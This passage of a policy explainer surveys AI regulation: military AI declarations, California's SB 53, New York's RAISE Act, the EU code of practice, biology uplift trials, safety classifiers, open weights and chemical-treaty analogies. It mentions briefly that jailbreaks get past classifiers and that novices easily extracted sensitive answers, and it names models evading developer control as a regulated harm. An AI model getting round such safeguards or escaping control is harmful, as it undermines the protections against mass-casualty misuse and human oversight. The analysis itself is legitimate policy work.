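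### The political declarations

Governments have also tried voluntary declarations, which need no consensus and can cover more than weapons. Under the American-led declaration of 2023, countries should review the legality of military AI, train staff to avoid automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off systems that misbehave. The declaration has a rough tier for "high-consequence" uses, which senior officials are supposed to oversee. Almost 60 countries had endorsed it by late 2024, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but Russia, China and India had not.

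An early version from February 2023 also included a provision for countries to keep humans involved in all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The final version that November left this out, so a country could endorse the whole declaration without promising anything about nuclear launch.

A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in 2023, where both the United States and China endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul the following year, the United States supported a more detailed text, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. The signatories included Canada, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States, China or India.

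The A Coruña declaration asks its signatories to keep people responsible for AI weapons, set clear chains of command, test systems and train their users. It has no inspections or penalties, and countries need to share information about their oversight only where national security allows. The refusals to sign are therefore hard to explain by the burden of complying. The Pentagon's directive requires testing, training and a responsible commander for autonomous weapons, so the United States declined to promise other governments much of what it already required of its own forces.

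## How do rules stop general-purpose models from helping to make weapons of mass destruction?

Rules against AI help with weapons of mass destruction mostly apply to the companies that train general-purpose models. Lawmakers have limited these rules to the largest models, usually identified by a compute threshold, and to a few catastrophic harms. For example, the rules require a company to assess whether its chatbot could help someone start an epidemic, but not whether it gives bad tax advice.

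The table compares five such measures.

| Measure | Models covered | Harms covered | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Over 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Report training, security and test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Senate framework, 2024 | Over 10^26 operations, if general-purpose or meant for certain sensitive fields | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats | Notify before training, get a licence before release | Never became law |
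| California's SB 53, 2025 | Over 10^26 operations | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Mostly in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Same as California | Same as California | Similar, plus filing with a state office | Takes effect in January 2027 |
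| EU code of practice, 2025 | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Assess and reduce risks, report to the EU's AI Office | Voluntary way to meet binding duties |

### The 10^26 threshold

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the 10^26 threshold, which is about five times the computation that Epoch AI, a research group, estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, was a thousand times lower, because a fairly small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen. Developers had to tell the government about their training runs, their protections against theft and the results of their safety tests, but their models did not have to pass those tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back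 in office.

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a stricter framework. Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* called it the first congressional framework to deal only with extreme risks from AI. It would have covered models that met the order's threshold and were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

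The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) would have applied controls at three stages. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware would vet their customers and report big purchases. Developers would notify an oversight body before training and build in safeguards. Before release, they would need a licence, which could allow open publication of a low-risk model but restrict a riskier one to vetted customers. The licensing body could consider only safeguards against the four listed threats, so it could not have refused a licence over bias or false news.

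The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought this list was too short. MIRI argued in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) that a model could escape its developer's control and cause a catastrophe even if all its users meant well. The objection is fair, and later laws in California and New York included loss of control.

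### California's SB 53

California passed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after its governor vetoed the broader SB 1047. The new law was "pared-back", according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a developer to count the computation it uses for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training run, so a company can't stay below the law's computation threshold by splitting its training into stages.

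The casualties or damage in the table count only if a model contributes to them in one of three ways:

- it gives expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The first item covers a person who uses a model's advice to make a biological weapon. But the second probably doesn't cover a person who closely directs a model in hacking a power grid, because a human is overseeing the attack.

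The law also excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in "a substantially similar form". This seems reasonable for a chatbot that only repeats a textbook, which adds little danger. But a model that finds the relevant pages and corrects a user's mistakes may be far more useful than the textbook, and its developer could still argue that every fact it supplied was public. The law excludes lawful activity by the federal government too, much as the EU's AI Act excludes the military.

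Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, what they do about it and how they protect their models from theft. They must follow the framework and publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Smaller developers above the compute threshold only have to publish basic facts about their models, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

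SB 53 does not specify how good the safeguards must be. A company could comply by publishing an unambitious framework and following it. If it broke its own framework, the maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company large enough to need a framework. Supporters can reply that publication lets outsiders compare companies, and that developers take a legal risk if they drop a published promise.

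Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. The theft of a model, for example, is reportable only if it leads to death or injury. That seems a mistake for biological weapons, since a warning would be most useful in the months between a theft and an attack.

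### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she complained that it would impose "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then amended it to resemble SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

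The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is still stricter than California's law in a few ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. A large developer can't operate a covered model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, and large developers pay for the office that oversees them. The state's financial regulator, which houses the office, can write further rules, so New York could tighten its requirements without a new law.

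### The EU's code of practice

The EU's binding duties come from the AI Act, and the code of practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to meet them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists the code's four systemic risks, which include harmful manipulation, a risk the American measures leave out. The Act defines systemic risk by a significant effect on the EU market, including through harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights, and has no equivalent of California's threshold of 50 casualties.

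Developers that sign the code's safety chapter write a framework, as in California, but they also decide in advance how much risk they will accept. They test the model, add safeguards, and send the AI Office a report on its risks when they put it on the market. Companies may refuse to sign, as Meta did, but they must still comply with the Act some other way. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in turnover could be fined up to $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

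### Federal bills and state laws

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. Several proposals in 2026 would have created one that also overrode state laws on the same subject (pre-emption).

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft's audit rule would still have gone further than SB 53, which only requires large developers to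 describe how they use outside assessors.

A House bill called the FRONTIER Act followed in July. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, thought it could become the first comprehensive federal framework for the most advanced models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

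Federal pre-emption could strengthen or weaken the rules on catastrophic risk. A federal power to block a model would be much stronger than anything in California's SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but Congress might instead override state laws and replace them with only light duties. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

The White House has also tried to limit state laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the RAISE Act could face such a lawsuit. After the Democrats won the November midterms, Smith expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought a federal standard had become possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for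 AI Policy*, 2026).

### Testing for dangerous abilities

All these measures depend on someone finding out whether a model is dangerous. The usual approach is an if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example involving weapons. If tests show that a model could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before releasing it. A model below that level needs no special safeguards, so ordinary models stay in the light tier.

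The cheapest tests are sets of exam questions. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). Many of the tasks in these tests have since become too easy to measure progress, according to *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk.

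A high score doesn't show that a beginner with the model could do anything dangerous. Biology takes practical skill, so a person can follow correct instructions and still ruin an experiment. Researchers therefore run controlled trials in which some beginners get AI models and others get only the internet.

### Do models help novices?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. They worked alone on tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Half could use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safeguard classifiers switched off.

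The models made no clear difference to whether people completed the core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have somewhat reduced people's chances or more than doubled them. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

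The results were very different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices written and programming problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The sample was small, with 57 people in two groups. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

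One explanation for the difference is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain only by practice. If so, better chatbots would not help much. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives another reason, based on the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks. One task began with a choice that required no manual skill, and the original analysis suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly. Only 29 had used a workable approach, often because the models gave the others bad advice. Twelve people succeeded at the task, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41%, compared with 21% under the original count.

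That matters because 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The biosecurity group SecureBio carried out the reanalysis with the think tank RAND. It also argues, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), that inexperience is weak protection. SecureBio works to reduce biological risks and may be inclined to stress them, but its analysis of the transcripts is specific enough to take seriously.

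The trials are therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 gave beginners little practical help in a laboratory, but poor evidence about the models of December 2026, which are several generations newer. No laboratory trial of similar size appears to have tested the newer models yet. METR notes that such studies often don't fit into commercial release schedules, so a company may have to decide on safeguards before it has the best evidence.

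### How a safeguard classifier works

A developer can restrict one subject without making the whole model less useful. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, and can also run a classifier that checks each prompt and answer for a defined class of content. If the classifier finds something dangerous, it stops the answer. Questions about other subjects, such as algebra, are unaffected. Anthropic uses such classifiers in real time and runs more powerful ones afterwards to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards.

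A company can build a classifier that detects worrying conversations about nuclear technology without holding nuclear secrets. Staff from the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's warheads, spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the agency then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's staff were allowed to see the list at its level of secrecy, and they used it to build the classifier.

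BABL AI's *Anthropic, U.S. Energy Agency Partner to Build AI Safeguards Against Nuclear Misuse* reports that, in preliminary tests, a classifier detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries, raised no false alarms and was 96% accurate overall. Anthropic had deployed it on some of Claude's traffic by August 2025 and planned to share the method with other developers.

The classifier raised no false alarms, but the test was too small to show whether its real false-alarm rate is one in 50 or one in 50,000. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that Anthropic tested it on just over 300 artificial prompts. If the three percentages come from the same test, only about a quarter of the prompts, or roughly 75, can have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 4% of harmless prompts would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of those 75.

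Anthropic has published larger tests of its broader classifiers, which focus on chemical and biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by about 24%. A successor described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) needed far less compute and refused only 0.05% of real traffic.

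These systems still have gaps. Determined testers have found working jailbreaks, and a classifier that examines one conversation at a time can miss a project spread over many. A company can also fail to switch the classifier on, a lapse that better accuracy wouldn't prevent. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 11 months on a channel used by contractors, affecting 133 million exchanges (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The contractors were presumably easier to trace than anonymous customers, which reduces the danger.

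### Ten million conversations

Even a very accurate classifier mostly flags harmless conversations, because dangerous ones are so rare. Suppose 100 out of 10 million conversations with a model are dangerous, and a classifier detects 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 95 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
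| Dangerous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | About 10,000 | About 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. At ten minutes per flag, human review would take about 1,680 hours, or a week for 42 full-time staff.

Wrongly flagging 10,000 of 10 million conversations to stop 95 dangerous ones may be acceptable if a flagged user only loses one answer, but it is disastrous if the company closes accounts or calls the police.

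A second check reduces false alarms. Suppose a slower, more thorough classifier looks only at the flagged conversations, keeps 95% of the dangerous ones and clears 99% of the harmless ones. About 90 dangerous and 100 harmless conversations remain, so nearly half the flags are now correct. But the system now misses ten dangerous conversations instead of five. The calculation assumes that the second classifier can correctly judge the harmless conversations that the first one got wrong, which is optimistic.

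False alarms also affect some users more than others. A teenager asking for help with an essay on Shakespeare will almost never set off a bioweapon classifier, but a vaccine researcher might do so every week. Suppose 50,000 of the 10 million conversations are about legitimate work on dangerous germs, and half of the false alarms occur there. Then the classifier blocks 5,000 of those conversations, or 10%, which is annoying enough that some researchers will switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

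### Access for vetted users

One remedy is to exempt people who need the information. Anthropic lets some users use models without these classifiers, and the 2024 Senate framework would have allowed licences limited to vetted customers. A developer might check that an applicant works at a real laboratory, has a relevant project and protects its accounts from theft. The developer can then make the public classifier stricter, because the people it would inconvenience most have separate access.

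Vetting confirms a person's identity better than their intent. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) says companies struggle to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone trying to learn how to build a bomb. Even a scientist's credentials don't always show intent. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). The company could not determine whether their research was legitimate, according to the New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026).

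Those cases also suggest that the risk extends beyond novices using chatbots. A trained scientist already has the practical skills that participants in the 2025 trial lacked, and so would need much less help from a model. Vetting would also favour people at large universities and companies over students, independent researchers and scientists in poorer countries, whose institutions the company doing the vetting may not recognise.

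### Open-weight models and data filtering

Classifiers and vetting work only while the developer runs the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download and run it. Users can then leave out the classifier, and can often undo the model's training to refuse with a modest amount of further training. The developer can't recall the copies or see what people do with them.

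Removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it, is the main safeguard that can still work after a model's weights are published. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this for biological threats with fairly small models. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material and lost none of their unrelated abilities. However, they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt.

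The Chinese company Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger scale with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. Removing material about cyberattacks from the training data cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement.

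Hacking skills may be especially hard to remove by filtering training data, because a model that is very good at ordinary programming can work out much of hacking without specialised examples. Filtering could work better for biological and nuclear weapons, which depend more on particular facts. Filtering out hacking material is also likely to make a model somewhat worse at helping security staff, who use the same skills to find flaws before criminals do.

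Narrow laws do little to restrict open weights. SB 53 applies equally to developers that publish weights, but they don't need anyone's approval to release a model as long as they publish its risk assessment by the time it is released. The act's preamble acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. If the weights of those models had been published, people would already have copies by the time a legislature acted.

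## Why is the line hard to draw for a general-purpose model?

A general-purpose model is hard to put in a tier because the same copy can do both harmless and lethal work. A rule that covers the model also covers its harmless work, while one limited to lethal work depends on someone finding out what users do with the model, and armies keep much of that secret.

### One model, four tasks

Suppose a company in California trains a language model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earns $2 billion a year. It sells access to the public and to an army, whose officers use the model to summarise drone footage, rank possible targets and draft strike orders. A student uses the same model to answer chemistry questions.

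The table classifies each task under three sets of use-based rules: the Pentagon's directive and the 2024 framework, as applied to an American army, and the AI Act, as applied to a European one.

| Task | Pentagon directive | US framework of 2024 (rescinded) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise drone footage | No senior review | High-impact only if a risky decision rests mainly on the summary | Outside the Act |
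| Rank targets | No senior review if a person then selects the target | Probably high-impact | Outside the Act |
| Draft a strike order | No senior review if a person selected the target | Unclear | Outside the Act |
| Answer a student's questions | Does not apply | Does not apply | Light duties: the student must know it is a machine |

The directive and the framework treated ranking targets differently, because the framework probably required extra testing even when a person made the final choice. Since the framework ended, no public American rule appears to put ranking targets in a stricter tier than summarising a report.

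The strike order may fall outside all the rules. Suppose an officer selects a building, the model swaps two digits of its coordinates in the draft, and the officer signs without noticing. The missile then hits a building that nobody selected. The missile isn't an autonomous weapon, and the officer had already decided what to attack, so the framework may not have applied either.

SB 53 and the AI Act's duties for the most capable models are rules on models, so they apply to the company whatever its customers do. They cover this model because it exceeds both laws' compute thresholds and is not exclusively military. The company must assess whether a stranger could use the model to make a chemical weapon, and it may run a classifier on the student's questions. Neither law requires it to check how well the model ranks targets for an army.

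Safeguards based on content can also conflict with rules based on purpose. An officer who asks how to clean nerve agent off a vehicle is doing protective work, which the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, but a classifier might block the question. If the student's school used the model to mark exams, the AI Act would treat that as a high-risk use, even though the model and the chemistry would be the same.

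### The argument of "Mind the Gap"

In this example, a student's homework gets more safeguards than an army's target list. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) blamed this kind of imbalance on a preoccupation with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wanted policymakers to look instead at intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR), where AI was already putting civilians' lives at risk.

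Critics objected to compute thresholds and limits on publishing weights, the usual policies against CBRN misuse. President Biden's executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 training operations. Almost no model exceeded that in 2024, so the order required no reports on most of the models that militaries were trying out. A small model trained on narrow military data could also outperform a much larger general model on a given military task.

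Khlaaf and colleagues would rather control data. Commercial models learn from personal information that developers scrape from the web or buy from brokers, and the same information can help an army identify and find people. Keeping a model's weights secret would not be enough to protect this information, because researchers have extracted training data by querying models. Having a model "unlearn" a person's data can make that data easier to reconstruct.

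Commercial models could also weaken the armies that use them. An enemy could plant malicious text on websites that developers scrape, or influence the people who rate a model's answers during training. Defence engineers normally want to trace every component of a system to its source, which nobody can do for a model trained on much of the internet. The paper concludes that militaries may need to keep their AI separate from commercial models. It acknowledges that a purely military model would still make mistakes and could leak data through its answers.

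Events since 2024 have supported the main complaint. Claude was used in a targeting system and then in a war, while most new laws on advanced models dealt with what private users might do. The point about thresholds is probably out of date because leading models have grown, but you still can't tell from a threshold how an army uses a model.

The argument about personal data is weaker. The reported error at Minab came from old official records, not from anything a chatbot had learned about civilians. Lavender did use personal data, but according to the paper, Lavender isn't a foundation model. A hostile intelligence service could also buy location records from a broker, which would be more exact and more recent than anything a language model had learned in training.

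CBRN misuse also looks less hypothetical than it did in 2024. Novices with AI have since beaten experts on several computer-based biology tests, and Anthropic has blocked scientists whose work might have supported biological weapons. Legislators can pass both a rule against such misuse, which binds developers, and a rule on targeting, which binds armies. But they have limited time, and a company with good CBRN safeguards can call its model safe without anyone having tested it on a target list.

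### Five places to draw the line

A regulator could sort the four tasks by the model's training compute, its measured ability, its maker's stated purpose, its actual use, or who is using it.

| Line | What a regulator must see | What it misses | What it covers needlessly | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Training records and hardware bills | Small but capable models | Large models in harmless uses | A few big developers |
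| Measured ability | Results of realistic tests | Abilities nobody tested | Models that do well only in tests | Developers and testers |
| Stated purpose | Contracts, manuals and advertising | Uses the maker did not foresee or mention | Products with an alarming label and a dull job | Makers, and customers who change the purpose |
| Actual use | Users' records, including secret ones | Hidden uses | Trivial uses in a listed field | Users |
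| Identity of the user | Proof of who users are and where they work | Insiders and stolen accounts | Honest people without credentials | Users, and companies that vet them |

Compute is a popular measure because, as CSET notes, it is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to get harder. Regulators would have to decide whether to count the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data, or uses on a failed run that it has to repeat. If a model keeps learning after release, they would also have to decide whether all its later running counts as training. States could decide differently, so a model could fall under the law in one state but not in another.

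A technical trigger also encourages companies to design around it. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) compares compute thresholds to European rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted one method of changing DNA. Seed companies produced similar crops outside the rules by turning to radiation and chemicals that cause random mutations. The researchers also worry that a compute threshold could accidentally cover a climate model, but a law can avoid this by covering only general-purpose models, as SB 53 does. Lawmakers can update a threshold, too. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold, while SB 53 only requires a yearly reassessment.

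Measured ability is a closer guide to danger, but a regulator has to know which ability to measure. A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects that tests before release would have to anticipate every task, tool and setting, including tools not yet invented. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if a dangerous result triggers the law, developers have a reason not to look for one.

A model can also be good at one of the army's tasks and bad at another. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of language models based on military doctrine, found them more reliable at spotting facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing competing values or judging whether an attack would be proportionate. On that evidence, the model in the example might be fit to summarise footage but not to rank targets, and a single score for "military ability" would not show this difference.

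The maker's stated purpose is easy to check, but a company that sells a general-purpose model can truthfully say it did not build the model for any of these four tasks. The AI Act partly deals with this by transferring the maker's duties to a customer who changes a system's purpose. The customer may then be responsible for a model that it did not train and can't inspect.

Actual use is the best criterion for separating the four tasks, since ranking targets is dangerous whichever model does it. But it also requires the most intrusive checks. A regulator would need to read prompts on a classified network to find out whether officers who said they wanted summaries had started asking for target lists.

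It is easy to identify the user when a model serves an army, but hard when it serves millions of strangers. Knowing who the user is would separate the student from the officers, which is roughly how the AI Act's military exclusion works, but it wouldn't distinguish an officer's request for a summary from the same officer's request for a ranking.

### The case for leaving models alone

The weaknesses of compute and test scores are a large part of the case for regulating uses only. Wang and colleagues argue that a law can set common standards of fairness for programs that screen tenants, borrowers or job applicants, because they all make decisions about people. The uses of a general-purpose model have no such shared risk. Invented citations matter in a legal brief, security flaws matter in computer code, and neither matters much in a bedtime story. These uses share only the model's technical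 properties, which are a poor guide to any particular harm. The researchers conclude that rules on general-purpose models tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

Use-based rules also let people who understand the harm make the decisions. A military lawyer knows what makes an attack disproportionate, and a medical regulator knows what makes a dose unsafe, but an agency that oversees AI models would have to know both. Use-based rules still apply when a new kind of model appears. They fit legal tradition too. Courts don't hold telephone makers liable for crimes planned by phone, and Perault notes that internet law has applied to browsers and websites, not to the technical protocols beneath them.

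This view has a further advantage for an army, because a rule that officers must check recent images before a strike would cover a target list from Claude, from older software or from an analyst using paper files. A rule on language models would cover only the list from Claude, and if the reporting on Minab is right, it might have missed the cause of the error.

Regulating models can also waste effort on trivial products. Tech Policy Press gives the example of an image model adapted to recommend clothes. It adds that good design of the underlying model can't settle whether a particular application should exist.

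The obvious exception is a user who intends to break the law. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues that only developers can reduce some harms, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes human control. Wang and colleagues largely accept this. They would allow technical triggers as a last resort where three conditions hold:

- rules on uses are demonstrably impractical;
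- the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology;
- the benefits of the trigger outweigh its costs.

They think AI that helps non-experts cause a pandemic might qualify. In the example, their test would probably justify model-based duties for dangerous chemistry and use-based rules for the army's three tasks. That division is sensible, but it only works if somebody writes the rules for the army.

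### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan think both camps have chosen the wrong target, and they compare drug companies with banks. A drug manufacturer can do little to make a pill more dangerous once it has left the factory, so regulators approve drugs one at a time. A bank's mistakes can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight, so regulators watch the whole bank. An AI developer is more like a bank, because it keeps changing, monitoring and defending its models after release.

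A law on companies could cover dangers that don't come from a finished model, which a law on models would miss. For example, a foreign government might steal a powerful training method, an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor safety, or a company might quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent both. Legislators can also follow annual research spending more easily than the changing details of training. SB 53 already partly takes this approach, because it uses compute and revenue to choose the companies and then regulates how they manage risk.

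But a spending trigger would miss many military suppliers. Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026) describes Smack Technologies, which had secured $32 million to build AI trained on combat data. That is about 3% of the $1 billion a year that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest as a possible trigger. They designed the trigger for the dangers of the most advanced AI, so missing these suppliers is not a flaw in their argument, but it means regulating big developers can't replace rules on what armies do.

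### What the chemical weapons treaty did

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 dealt with a similar problem, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have peaceful uses. It bans any toxic chemical intended for a prohibited purpose and reserves close monitoring for the riskiest chemicals.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, publishes a definition under which toxic chemicals and their ingredients are chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose. The exemption applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists and is legal in a waterworks, but it becomes a chemical weapon when someone plans to gas people with it. A new poison is illegal as a weapon as soon as a chemist invents it, without anyone having to update a list.

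Three lists, called schedules, then add duties for particular chemicals. Schedule 1 includes sarin and ricin, which have little or no peaceful use. According to OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*, governments must declare their activities with listed chemicals, and inspectors visit plants to check the declarations. Members may trade Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals only with one another. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state at very short notice, and that state can't refuse. Governments must write the treaty's bans into their criminal law, so the bans also bind individuals.

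The treaty has worked fairly well. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But Syria, which joined in 2013, used sarin again in 2017, according to UN and OPCW investigators.

A ban by purpose could easily cover AI, and the difficulty lies in checking it. Several features that help chemical inspectors have no counterpart for model weights:

- **Quantity.** A laboratory that tests gas masks needs very little nerve agent, so a full tank is evidence of a weapons programme. One copy of a model is enough for both a student and an army.
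- **Copying.** Someone who steals a barrel of poison has one barrel. Someone who steals a file of weights can make thousands of copies, and the owner may not notice.
- **Destruction.** Inspectors can watch workers burn a stockpile. They can watch a company delete a file, but can't confirm that no other copy exists.
- **Commercial value.** Schedule 1 costs industry little because hardly anyone needs those chemicals. The most capable AI models are among the most useful, so a strict top tier would restrict products that many people want.

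The biggest difference is political. Nearly all governments agreed that nobody should use poison gas, but many of them want AI that ranks targets. The treaty's inspectors check compliance with a ban that governments had already accepted, and no such ban exists for most military uses of AI.

Some features do carry over. A compute threshold works a bit like a schedule, because training a leading model takes a large data centre, which is easier to find than a file. If the developer hosts the model, the number and pattern of a user's questions could also be evidence of purpose. One question about a pesticide is weak evidence, but 300 questions about making and storing its most toxic relatives would justify a closer look. Neither method works once people can run downloaded weights on their own computers.

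AI may also make the original treaty harder to enforce. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by its scientific advisers, describes software that plans how to make a molecule and laboratories that run experiments for remote customers. A person who combined them might design and make a complex chemical without ever handling the ingredients, so tracking purchases of chemicals and equipment would give only a partial picture. The advisers suggest adding checks on users and models to the treaty's ban, which is based on purpose. Providers would block attempts to design banned chemicals, test their models for dangerous abilities before release, and verify users' identity and, where appropriate, their employer and purpose.

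### Separate models for the military

If armies had their own models, an inspector could tell whether a system was military without reading anyone's prompts. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, cites the view that armed forces must develop their own models to truly embrace the technology. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf has argued that commercial models pose a much greater safety and security threat than models built for military purposes.

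Most of the AI systems that the Pentagon calls separate from commercial models are only partly separate. Its internal AI platform, GenAI.mil, launched in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that it was adding military versions of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August. A defence official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) said the new ChatGPT was separate from the commercial model in order to protect sensitive data. Given that reason, it seems to be a separate installation of a similar model rather than a model trained on different data.

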